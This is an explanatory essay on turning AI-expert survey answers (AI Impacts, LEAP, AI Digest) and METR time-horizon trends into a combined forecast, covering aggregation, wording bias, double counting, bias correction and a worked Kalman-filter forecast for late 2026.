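The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has the longest record. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, whose results came out in September 2026. In December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. According to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site, 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10%, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

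The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tries to keep the sample representative by writing to every author it can find and paying respondents. It also describes the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk have no special reason to reply. Randomly chosen groups receive different versions of a question, which is the survey's most useful feature for a forecaster.

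The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and all three groups answer the same questions. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered the first wave in the summer of 2025, so the institute can separate changes of mind from changes in who replied. The institute's post on the wave gives no response rate.

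The third survey, which the website AI Digest runs every year with the AI Futures Project, is open to anyone, so it has no response rate. Participants predict benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The 2025 edition had 413 forecasters, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The 2026 edition closed on 25 January.

### From many answers to one curve

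The Expert Survey asks half of its respondents for the years by which a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half are given years and supply the probabilities. Either way, each person provides three points, and the analyst draws a curve through them that gives a probability for every year. The analyst then merges hundreds of these curves into one.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reran both steps on the 2023 data with other methods. Earlier analysts had fitted a gamma distribution, a standard two-parameter curve that can match two of a respondent's points but generally not the third. They chose the curve with the smallest squared error in the probabilities, which counts a miss of five percentage points near 99% the same as one near 50%. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years (odds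 of 9 to 1), but the fitted curve put it at 99.98% (about 7,000 to 1). Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. When he replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, the merged curve hardly moved, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The method for merging the curves matters much more. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. For a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000 years. Earlier analysts therefore averaged the probabilities at each year. This limits the effect of extreme answers, but the result can still differ a good deal from the median. For example, respondents who estimated the chance of full automation within 20 years gave a mean of 12.3% and a median of 2%.

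At later dates, the median is higher than the mean. If 15% of respondents put almost no probability on full automation at any date, the mean can't rise much above 85%, but the median can approach 100%. The median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve, which makes the forecast look more certain.

A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more influence. Forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to 3.2%, compared with an ordinary average of 5.5%. If the lower forecast is 0.1% instead, the combined forecast falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%. Adamczewski could not use this method on this survey because many people answered 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% makes the combined odds zero.

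The table compares the original method with his preferred one, which also merges the answers about tasks with those about occupations.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The median year for occupations is 2116 in the original paper. The last row changes several choices at once, so comparing it with the other rows doesn't isolate the effect of any one choice. Adamczewski rates the effect of the fitted curve as minimal and the effect of the aggregation method as high, but he has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

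The case for using the median is stronger for time horizons. Suppose five people predict horizons of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 100 hours. The mean is 24.6 hours, or 9.9 if the forecaster averages the logarithms, as a model on a logarithmic scale would require. The median is 6 hours on both scales, and would still be 6 if the fifth person had predicted 1,000. However, using the median discards the size of the fifth prediction, which may have been well informed.

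### From a date to a value

The model tracks a value at each date, but many survey questions ask for the date of a value. For the best result achieved so far, which can't fall, the two are linked exactly. If $T$ is the date on which the horizon reaches a level $R$, then

$$P(T\le t)=P(H(t)\ge R).$$

If a panel gives even odds of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2028, its median horizon for that date is 24 hours. But its answers give only one point of the distribution for each date. To get the rest, the forecaster has to assume a shape for growth, and the simplest is steady doubling. For example, if the horizon is 3 hours at the end of 2026, it has to double three times in two years to reach 24 hours, or once every eight months.

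| Panel's answer for 24 hours | Implied doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance by the end of 2027 | 4 months | 192 hours |
| 50% chance by the end of 2028 | 8 months | 24 hours |
| 75% chance by the end of 2030 | 16 months | 8.5 hours |

The panel thus gives a 25% chance of at least 192 hours at the end of 2028 and a 75% chance of at least 8.5 hours. The upper quartile is three doublings above the median, and the lower quartile is 1.5 doublings below it. A standard Kalman filter represents uncertainty only by a variance, so it would make these two distances equal and understate the chance of very fast progress.

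Some survey answers are conditional and need to be converted to unconditional probabilities first. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives unconditional probabilities of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% around 2057. The calculation is rough because it multiplies medians from separate questions, but quoting 2050 as the date by which experts give AGI a 50% chance would be about seven years too early.

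The Expert Survey's main milestone can't be converted into a time horizon, because no one knows what horizon it requires. In December 2024, researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone that AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. If that required a horizon of 2,000 hours, a working year, reaching it by 2042 would take 9.3 more doublings from Claude Mythos Preview's level in May 2026, or one about every 21 months. Horizons have been doubling several times as fast. The researchers may expect progress to slow sharply, or they may think the milestone requires a horizon far longer than a year, and we can't tell which from their answers. A forecaster who models time horizons can learn from this survey how survey answers go wrong, but can't enter its dates as measurements. LEAP and AI Digest ask about benchmarks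 directly, including LEAP's question on the 80% time horizon, so their answers need much less interpretation.

### Wording

In the same round of the Expert Survey, the median year for high-level machine intelligence was 2042 and the median year for the automation of all occupations was 2098. The two years should be nearly the same, because a job consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every job. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. In the 2023 round, the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, while the question about all occupations followed several about particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver. Respondents who have just thought about surgeons may well think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" would not bring to mind.

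People who cite a survey also choose which of its results to report. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported a date for human-level AI, six gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks, and one gave both dates.

Asking for a probability instead of a year also changes the answer, although the equation above requires the two answers to agree. In 2023, respondents who were asked for a year gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Those who were asked for a probability gave only a 30% chance at 20 years and a 50% chance at 40 years. AI Impacts assigned people to the two groups at random, so the difference comes from how the question was asked. A forecaster who converts dates into values therefore adds a framing error to the error from the assumed growth curve.

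Readers can also misunderstand what a question measures. For one set of scenarios, LEAP asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched rapid progress, and the average answer was 23%. The report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% if they expect that share of the panel to choose rapid progress. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute changed the text after titotal, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected.

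A larger sample doesn't reduce errors caused by a question's wording, and researchers can detect them only by asking the question in at least two ways. If the answers to two versions differ by one doubling, the forecaster can enter them as separate readings, each with its own bias. When a panel sees only one version, as LEAP's does for most questions, the forecaster needs to add variance to account for the unmeasured effect of wording.

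### Answers that go out of date

The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Suppose that a panel in December 2024 expected horizons to double every seven months, and they actually doubled every four. By September 2026, the panel's path would be 2.25 doublings too low, a factor of nearly five. If the forecaster enters this path as a September 2026 opinion, the filter treats it as new evidence that the latest models' long horizons are flukes. The forecaster should instead date it December 2024, so that the filter weighs it against that month's data and then updates on everything since. In a test on past data, the path should still not affect forecasts made before September 2026, because nobody outside the project could have used it.

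Survey answers can go out of date quickly. Researchers' median year for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. According to AI Impacts, the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question, in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Researchers who could foresee revising their dates would revise them now, so the past decline is not in itself a reason to extrapolate. Continuing it at five years per fourteen months would put the median at about 2034 by September 2026. A long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that researchers adjust too slowly, but three in a row would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance.

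Important news can also arrive while a survey is open. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, 138 people responded before OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, and 275 responded afterwards. A forecaster who has the individual answers can treat the two groups as separate surveys with different dates.

The distance to the target date matters as much as the date of the answer. A LEAP question about the end of the year looks eight months ahead in April but only one month ahead in November. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, used past forecasts of German economic growth to estimate how uncertainty shrinks as the target date approaches. In mid-September, a plausible 80% interval extended 0.35 percentage points on either side of the forecast for the current year and 2 points for the next year. A model that gave both forecasts the same error variance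 would give far too much weight to the next-year forecast.

### Who replies

Around the turn of 2025, AI Digest's forecasters gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. At about the same time, the researchers in the Expert Survey gave 2042 for AI that is better at every task. Part of the gap may come from the inclusion of physical tasks, since robots lag behind chatbots. But the groups also differ. AI Digest's forecasters are volunteers who enjoy forecasting AI and probably follow it closely, while AI Impacts invited the researchers because they had published papers.

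Comparable samples can differ even more, as an example on another subject shows. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the audience of an event at Harvard University with the researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey. The median probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar loss of power was in the 40–60% range for the audience and 5% for the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, but it also answered a slightly different question more than two years later, so selection doesn't account for the whole difference.

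AI Impacts checked its 2023 survey for selection bias by looking up details of people who had not replied. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the population, so this could not change the overall result much. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply, and they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. AI Impacts concludes that a representative sample would have given somewhat earlier dates.

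Such a check misses people who were never invited. The companies with the most capable models publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names, so the sample probably includes too few of their staff. This matters most when unreleased models are far ahead of public ones. A forecaster could give lab staff more weight, but those staff also own shares and have careers that depend on fast progress. Reporting the groups separately, as LEAP does with experts, superforecasters and the public, at least lets readers see how their answers differ.

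### Counting the trend twice

Panellists look at METR's chart before they answer, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters did when they shortened their doubling times. A model that combines the panellists' forecasts with METR's trend therefore counts the trend twice, because it has already influenced the forecasts.

A small example shows the damage. Suppose that the trend forecast has a typical error of 2 doublings, and that the panel has private knowledge which would by itself give an equally accurate forecast, with unrelated errors. The panel averages the two, which gives it an error variance of 2 and a typical error of 1.41 doublings. The model sees a trend with variance 4 and a survey with variance 2, assumes that their errors are unrelated, and weights them by precision, one third to two thirds. But half of the survey is itself the trend, so the trend really gets two thirds of the weight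 and the private knowledge one third. The combined error has the variance

$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^2\cdot 4+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2\cdot 4\approx 2.2,$$

or a typical error of 1.49. The survey alone would have done better. The model, meanwhile, reports a typical error of only 1.15, because it believes that it has two independent sources.

If the forecaster knows the covariance $c$ between the two errors, the best weight for the survey is

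$$w_s=\frac{\sigma_m^2-c}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_s^2-2c},$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the error variances of the trend and the survey. In the example $c$ is 2, and the survey gets all the weight. This is one explanation for what Ang and his colleagues found for American inflation, where adding models to a professional survey rarely improved it.

Nobody knows $c$, but repeated surveys of the same people can help estimate it. If the trend forecast rises by one doubling after a new model, and the panel typically raises its own by half a doubling, the panel probably gives the trend about half the weight. LEAP's monthly waves could eventually support such an estimate if the Institute repeats the same questions often enough. Some of the joint movement would be legitimate, since a new model gives both the trend forecaster and the panellists new evidence. A cleaner test would be to show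 the latest chart to a random half of the panel and compare the two halves' answers, though many in the other half will already have seen it.

### The bias term

Altuğ and Çakmaklı's model assumes that the panel's errors average out to zero. For AI, a forecaster can drop that assumption by adding a survey bias term, $b$:

$$s_t=F_t+b+\upsilon_t.$$

Here $s_t$ is the panel's forecast, $F_t$ is the model's forecast of the same quantity, and $\upsilon_t$ is the random error. On a logarithmic scale measured in doublings, $b = -1$ means the panel typically expects half the horizon it should.

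Resolved questions are the natural evidence for $b$. The forecaster estimates it by subtracting each outcome from the panel's forecast and averaging the differences. Suppose four questions about time horizons have resolved, with errors of −1.2, −0.3, −0.8 and +0.3 doublings. The average is −0.5, so the panel seems too cautious. But the errors vary so much that the standard error is 0.32, and with only four of them the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to +0.5, so the bias could have either sign.

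Adding questions helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Krüger and Plett show in a simple model of economic growth that two forecast errors are generally related whenever the periods between forecast and outcome overlap. Ten benchmark questions answered in January and resolved in December all cover the same year, so one breakthrough would push all ten errors in the same direction. If the correlation between the errors is 0.6, the ten contain about as much information on $b$ as 1.6 independent errors. The ordinary standard error is then too small, because it is calculated from how much the ten errors differ from one another, and the part they share doesn't differ.

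Errors on other subjects can't substitute for the missing ones. In 2025, AI Digest's forecasters were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI, so an average over all three wouldn't describe any of them. Accuracy on short-range forecasts also reveals little about accuracy on distant ones. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. The Expert Survey's long-range questions won't resolve for years, but it also includes nearer milestones. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave at least even odds that AI would be able to build a payment-processing site from scratch by 2028. Each such milestone will yield only one date, and people will dispute whether AI has met the milestone.

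Economists have far more data and still have to simplify. Krüger and Plett's German data include 1,307 forecast errors from 1991 to 2022, but these cover 525 different distances to the target, which leaves about 2.5 errors for each. They therefore pool neighbouring distances, and in their simplest version they estimate a single average error for all distances, the counterpart of $b$. They also assume that errors follow the same distribution over the whole period. That would be a bold assumption for a panel forecasting AI in 2026, even over just the past two years.

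Subtracting an uncertain bias can make a forecast worse. If the panel's random errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and the estimate of $b$ rests on $n$ independent questions, the expected squared error is $b^2+\sigma^2$ without the correction and $\sigma^2+\sigma^2/n$ with it. Correcting pays only if

$$b^2>\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

which means that the true bias must be larger than the standard error of its estimate. In the inflation studies it was not, and the correction wiped out most of the professional survey's advantage.

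A partial correction is safer. Suppose the forecaster starts from the belief that $b$ is probably near zero, with a typical size of $\tau$. The estimate then shrinks towards zero:

$$\hat b=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}\,\bar e,$$

where $\bar e$ is the average past error. With $\tau$ at 0.5 doublings, the −0.5 in the example becomes −0.35. If the four questions had shared much of their error, the forecaster should raise the $\sigma^2/n$ term, and the correction might fall to half its original size or less.

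Panellists can read their own results, so even a well-measured bias may be gone by the time a forecaster corrects for it. If a panel was one doubling too low last year, it may raise this year's forecasts by one doubling, and a forecaster who then adds another will be one doubling too high. Letting $b$ drift over time, as the deviation $\delta$ does, allows the model to adapt. But if $b$ drifts freely, it can absorb any gap between survey and trend, and the survey then no longer informs the forecast. With the data available for AI, a constant $b$ near zero with a large error variance is more defensible.

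### Disagreement and uncertainty

Imagine two panels that forecast next year's horizon. In the first, everyone expects 12 hours and thinks it could easily be four times higher or lower. In the second, half of the members expect 3 hours and half 48, and all of them are sure of their figure. The first panel has no spread and much uncertainty, and the second has a large spread and almost no uncertainty in any one mind. If $m_i$ is person $i$'s central forecast and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of that person's distribution, averaging all the distributions gives a total variance of

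$$\overline{\sigma_i^2}+\operatorname{Var}(m_i),$$

the average uncertainty of the members plus the spread between them.

Real panels show plenty of both individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts. In Adamczewski's combined curve for the 2023 survey, which expresses a typical expert's uncertainty, the chance of full automation rises from 20% in 2048 to 80% in 2103. The experts also disagreed with each other. For 2048, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave more than 60%. LEAP's experts were also divided on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report quartiles of 30% and 81%. Some of the spread in the automation data comes from wording, because Adamczewski merged differently phrased questions. He grants that a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided.

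The filter's error variance describes how far the panel's central forecast misses the outcome, which neither quantity measures by itself. A panel whose members agree can still miss by a wide margin, as American inflation forecasters did in 2021. Past misses are the best guide to this variance. For US growth, Krüger and Plett built intervals from past errors that clearly outperformed the ones professional economists gave. Since AI panels have few past errors, a forecaster can start from the total variance and gradually replace it with an estimate from past misses as questions resolve. AI Digest's published aggregate is the median of the individual medians and contains no measure of uncertainty, so the variance has to come from the individual answers or from another panel.

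The 95% confidence band that earlier reports on the Expert Survey drew around the average curve is much too narrow to use as the survey's uncertainty in the filter. It shows only how much the average would vary if AI Impacts had reached other researchers. With 1,580 independent answers, the standard error of a mean is about a fortieth of the spread between people. If individual forecasts of a time horizon had a spread of 2 doublings, the standard error would be 0.05 doublings, and the filter would treat the panel's forecast as accurate to within 4%. It would then give almost no weight to METR's measurements, however far they moved from what the panel had expected.

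## Fitting the combined model, with a worked forecast

On 20 April 2026, METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Suppose a forecaster that day wanted to predict the longest horizon at the end of the year from a trend, a survey and an old growth line. The inflation model can combine all three if its equations are adapted to a quantity that grows exponentially, as they are here. The error sizes in the example are assumptions.

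### The equations on a logarithmic scale

Write $y_t$ for the base-2 logarithm of the frontier time horizon, in hours, in month $t$. One unit of $y$ is one doubling, so 1.5 hours is 0.585 and 3 hours is 1.585. The model treats $y_t$ as a noisy reading of a level $\alpha_t$, which grows by a slope $\mu_t$:

$$y_t=\alpha_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\alpha_{t-1}+\mu_{t-1}+\eta_{\alpha,t},\qquad \mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\eta_{\mu,t}.$$

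The slope is the number of doublings per month, and its inverse is the doubling time. METR's measurement error is $\varepsilon_t$. Each $\eta$ is a random shock, so the level and the slope both follow random walks. The inflation equations also included a seasonal effect and a remainder that fades, but nothing suggests that a model of time horizons needs either.

A straight line on this scale has some support. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. However, Fithian found progress unusually easy between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The forecast here starts well above that range, at 1.5 hours, but a slope fitted to older readings includes some of this easier progress, because the 80% record was still 25 minutes when GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 (tdo, 2025,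 *tdko's Shortform*).

The record rises in steps, whenever METR adds a stronger model. In months without a reading, the filter moves the level forward by the slope, and the uncertainty about the level grows. METR also skips some models (its page had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, for example), so the record can stay flat while AI improves.

A survey that looks $k$ months ahead enters as

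$$s_t=\alpha_t+k\mu_t+b+\upsilon_t,$$

where $b$ is the panel's systematic error and $\upsilon_t$ its random error. The further ahead the panel looks, the more its answer depends on the slope. The bias probably grows with distance too. A panel that expects 0.1 doublings a month too few will be 0.84 doublings too low after 8.4 months and 2.4 too low after two years, so a value of $b$ from one horizon doesn't carry over to another.

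The reference path's value for the same date, $r_{t+k}$, enters as

$$r_{t+k}=\alpha_t+k\mu_t+\delta_t+\omega_t.$$

As in the inflation model, a negative deviation $\delta_t$ means that the path lies below what the model expects, and $\omega_t$ is random error. For a frozen trend line with slope $\mu^*$, though, simple algebra gives

$$\delta_t+\omega_t=(r_t-\alpha_t)+k\,(\mu^*-\mu_t).$$

Without shocks, the gap $\delta$ changes by $\mu^*-\mu_t$ each month, so after $k$ months it equals today's distance from the line plus $k(\mu^*-\mu_t)$. If the line doubles every 207 days and AI every 4.2 months, $\delta$ falls by about 0.09 doublings a month, or more than one doubling a year. No new measurement goes into $r_{t+k}$, so the variance of $\omega_t$ expresses how closely the forecaster believes AI will follow the line, rather than measurement error.

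### LEAP's question and its neighbours

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The period from 20 April to 31 December is 255 days, or 8.4 months. The table converts each forecast into the number of doublings from 1.5 hours.

| Source | Doublings | Implied doubling time | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 2.00 | 4.2 months | 6.0 hours |
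| LEAP experts, median | 1.18 | 7.1 months | 3.4 hours |
| LEAP superforecasters, median | 1.22 | 6.9 months | 3.5 hours |
| LEAP public, median | 1.00 | 8.4 months | 3.0 hours |
| Frozen 207-day line | 1.23 | 6.8 months | 3.5 hours |

The 4.2-month doubling time is close to the 131 days that METR had published in January for models since 2023, so a forecaster could have used that pace in April. METR's 89 days for models since 2024 would have given 10.9 hours. METR fitted all three of its doubling times (207, 131 and 89 days) to 50% horizons, but it describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. The few 80% readings agree with the faster pace. The 80% horizon rose from 25 minutes in August 2025 to 1.5 hours in April 2026, which is 1.85 doublings in about eight and a half months, or one every 4.6 months, although the two readings come from different task suites.

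The forecast also depends on the starting date. The trend in the table starts at 1.5 hours on 20 April. If the record-holding model was already two months old by then, the underlying level had risen by almost half a doubling since its release, and the same trend would give 8.3 hours.

The experts' median is almost the same as the old line, but this doesn't prove that they used it. Half the panel could have extended the fast trend while the other half expected a slowdown, and the median would fall in between. One panellist, Todd (2026), writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. Many of his forecasts landed halfway between the two trends, and for this question he predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9. Respondents' written reasons would be better evidence of how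 they made their forecasts than the match between two numbers.

The example dates the survey's medians to 20 April, the day the survey opened. This gives the forecaster slightly more information than was available, because the survey was open until 11 May and nobody had its medians on 20 April.

### Why b, δ and μ cannot all be free

The survey forecast is 3.4 hours, the reference path is at 3.5 hours and the current level is 1.5 hours. The model can reproduce all three numbers exactly in more than one way.

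| Explanation | Doubling time from now on | $b$ | $\delta$ | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel and the line are too low | 4.2 months | −0.82 | −0.77 | 6.0 hours |
| Growth is slowing down | 7.1 months | 0 | +0.05 | 3.4 hours |

Adding any amount $c$ to the slope and subtracting $kc$ from both $b$ and $\delta$ does not change the model's predictions for the survey or the path. If the slope, $b$ and $\delta$ are all free, the survey and the path therefore contain no information about the slope. The filter then estimates it from METR's readings alone, which makes the model a complicated form of trend extrapolation.

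New readings will eventually separate the two explanations. The slopes in the table differ by about 0.1 doublings a month, so with the error sizes assumed below, the gap takes around eight months to reach twice the typical error, by which time the year is over. Old readings are of limited help because the series is short. On the current suite, it contains only 21 models, 14 from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and seven that METR had added by 20 April, and only some of them set a record.

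The forecaster therefore has to restrict the model with outside beliefs. Believing that the constant $b$ is probably near zero lets the forecaster use the survey to estimate the slope. A second survey horizon would also help, because the difference between a panel's forecasts for 8 and 20 months ahead equals $12\mu$ plus noise. This works only if $b$ is the same at both horizons, which would not be true for the panel above with the slow growth rate.

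By April there was some reason to expect a negative $b$. On LEAP's FrontierMath question, Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, more than most of the panel, and AI reached 40% a year early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23%, also well above the panel's averages, and AI was at 53% by the end of 2025. Benchmark percentages don't convert neatly into time-horizon doublings, so these misses are better evidence for the sign of $b$ than for its size.

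### Weighting the trend and the survey

Assume that the trend forecast has a typical error of 0.6 doublings and the survey forecast has a typical error of 0.8, including the uncertainty about $b$. We can roughly check the 0.8 against LEAP's data. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that, across all LEAP questions, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts and individual uncertainty for the other half. If the same holds here, a total of 0.8 corresponds to a spread of 0.57 doublings between experts, which puts two thirds of them between 2.3 and 5.0 hours. Anyone with the individual answers can check this range.

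If the errors are independent, each source gets weight in proportion to its precision, $1/0.36$ for the trend and $1/0.64$ for the survey. The weights are 64% and 36%:

$$0.64\times 2.585+0.36\times 1.766=2.290,\qquad 2^{2.290}=4.9\text{ hours}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the covariance $c$ is $0.5\times 0.6\times 0.8=0.24$, and the survey's weight falls to

$$\frac{0.36-0.24}{0.36+0.64-2\times 0.24}=0.23.$$

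The forecast rises to 5.3 hours. The survey has a larger error than the trend, so it adds less information when it shares more of that error with the trend.

The errors cannot be independent, even if the panellists never look at METR's chart, because some of what will happen before December is unpredictable on 20 April and will affect both forecasts in the same way. The next table shows one set of assumptions that adds up to the trend's 0.6.

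| Source of error in the trend forecast | Assumed size | Variance at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 0.25 doublings | 0.06 |
| Today's slope | 0.04 doublings a month | 0.11 |
| Future shocks to the level | 0.1 doublings a month | 0.08 |
| Future shocks to the slope | 0.007 doublings a month | 0.01 |
| Error in METR's final reading | 0.3 doublings | 0.09 |

The last three rows sum to about 0.18, and the survey's error must contain them too unless the panel can foresee shocks. That alone gives a correlation of 0.38. The Kalman filter takes care of this automatically. It compares the survey with $\alpha_t+k\mu_t$, which has a variance of 0.175, and gives the survey the weight

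$$g=\frac{0.175}{0.175+(0.64-0.184)}=0.28.$$

The filter lowers the estimate of the current horizon from 1.5 to 1.42 hours and raises the estimate of the doubling time from 4.2 to 4.5 months, which changes the forecast to 5.1 hours. Most of the change comes from the doubling time, because small errors in it matter more over eight months.

When the correlation is above 0.75, the formula gives the survey a negative weight. At 0.9 the combined forecast is 8.1 hours, higher than the forecast from either source. A negative weight can be right in principle, because two forecasters who err together may both be too low, with the less accurate one lower still. But using one requires knowing the correlation exactly, which nobody does, so a forecaster who gets a negative weight for the survey should set it to zero.

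With a long record of past forecasts, there would be no need to assume any of these error sizes. Chen and Maung (2020), in *Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data*, start from the usual regression of outcomes on forecasts, here

$$y=\omega_0+\omega_1 f_{\text{trend}}+\omega_2 f_{\text{survey}}+\varepsilon.$$

The intercept $\omega_0$ corrects for a constant bias, and the weights don't have to add up to one. Chen and Maung let all the coefficients change smoothly over time, because a forecast that was best before a structural break may not be best afterwards. In their simulations, this did better than existing methods when such breaks occurred. Estimating the weights from a short window of data lets them adapt quickly after a break but makes them less precise. LEAP's question will provide only one outcome, in January 2027, from which to estimate three coefficients.

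### Adding the frozen line

Suppose the forecaster sees a two-in-three chance that the horizon will end the year within about 0.8 doublings of the 207-day line, and sets $\delta$ to zero. The line then gets the same weight as the survey. If $\delta$ instead has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 doublings, the line's total variance is $0.64+4=4.64$ and it gets very little weight. All but one of the rows below treat the errors as independent.

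| Sources | Weights (trend, survey, line) | Forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend and survey | 64%, 36%, – | 4.9 hours | 3.2–7.5 hours |
| Trend and survey, correlation 0.5 | 77%, 23%, – | 5.3 hours | 3.2–8.8 hours |
| With the line, $\delta=0$ | 47%, 26%, 26% | 4.5 hours | 3.1–6.5 hours |
| With the line, loose $\delta$ | 61%, 34%, 5% | 4.8 hours | 3.2–7.3 hours |

With a loose $\delta$, the forecast horizon finishes about 37% above the line. In the model, most of that gap comes from the deviation, estimated at −0.39 doublings, and the rest from random error. The line mainly serves to measure that gap in this version. With $\delta$ set to zero, the line lowers the forecast by 0.4 hours and makes it look more certain.

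The second effect is hard to justify if the experts had the old line in mind, because the line is then counted twice. If they simply copied it, the survey and the line are one source, and the forecast goes back to 4.9 hours. The same problem can arise in inflation forecasting. Using Turkish data, Altuğ and Çakmaklı found that the random errors in the target and in the two-month survey tended to move together, and their model estimates that covariance instead of assuming it is zero.

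An easier mistake is to enter the line every month as if it were new information, when it should enter only once. The Turkish and Brazilian targets came about once a year, and each was a new decision by people who knew the economy, but a frozen line doesn't change from month to month. If the filter reads it eight times and treats the errors as independent, the line gets 74% of the weight and the forecast falls to 3.8 hours, with a typical error of only 0.24 doublings.

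### The outcome so far

On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The filter, which had already combined the trend and the survey, had predicted 1.55 hours by then, so the reading was one doubling above the prediction. With the assumed errors, the filter treats 40% of that difference as real progress and the rest as noise, which raises its December forecast from 5.1 to 6.6 hours.

One high reading barely changes the slope, because we can't tell from it whether growth has sped up or a single model was unusually good. People often draw stronger conclusions from one reading. When GPT-5 scored 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter under tdo's post called it strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* and couldn't see any model reaching eight times that score within the year. No model did by December, but nine months after GPT-5 the record was 7.4 times GPT-5's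 score.

The question has not resolved. Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours on METR's old suite is still below the experts' forecast of 3.4, but indirect evidence suggests a higher figure. In late October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours was on track. Naam's benchmark-based estimate, converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, is about nine hours, 33 times the 16 minutes he finds for real research tasks at OpenAI. He considers benchmark-based figures misleading about real work, but LEAP asked about METR's measure. If nine hours is right, every combined forecast in the table was too low.

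To use readings from the November suite that Kinniment and colleagues presented, the forecaster can add the conversion between the two suites to the model as a constant offset.

### Pooling the distributions

The filter returns one bell curve on the logarithmic scale. Pooling combines the forecasters' whole distributions instead, without a model of how they arose. Write $p_1$ for the trend's distribution, $p_2$ for the survey's and $w_i$ for weights that add up to one. The linear pool averages the probabilities,

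$$f(y)=w_1\,p_1(y)+w_2\,p_2(y),$$

and the logarithmic pool multiplies them,

$$f(y)\propto p_1(y)^{w_1}\,p_2(y)^{w_2}.$$

With equal weights, the linear pool has a median of 4.7 hours and an 80% interval from 2.1 to 9.1. The logarithmic pool has a median of 4.9 hours, the same as precision weighting, but its interval, from 2.7 to 8.9, is wider than the one from precision weighting. These two medians match because the logarithmic pool of two bell curves is another bell curve, centred on the precision-weighted average of their centres. If both exponents were 1 instead of one half, the result would be exactly the precision-weighted forecast for independent errors. Exponents that add up to one treat the two sources together as a single source of average precision, which is a safer assumption when both are based on the same charts.

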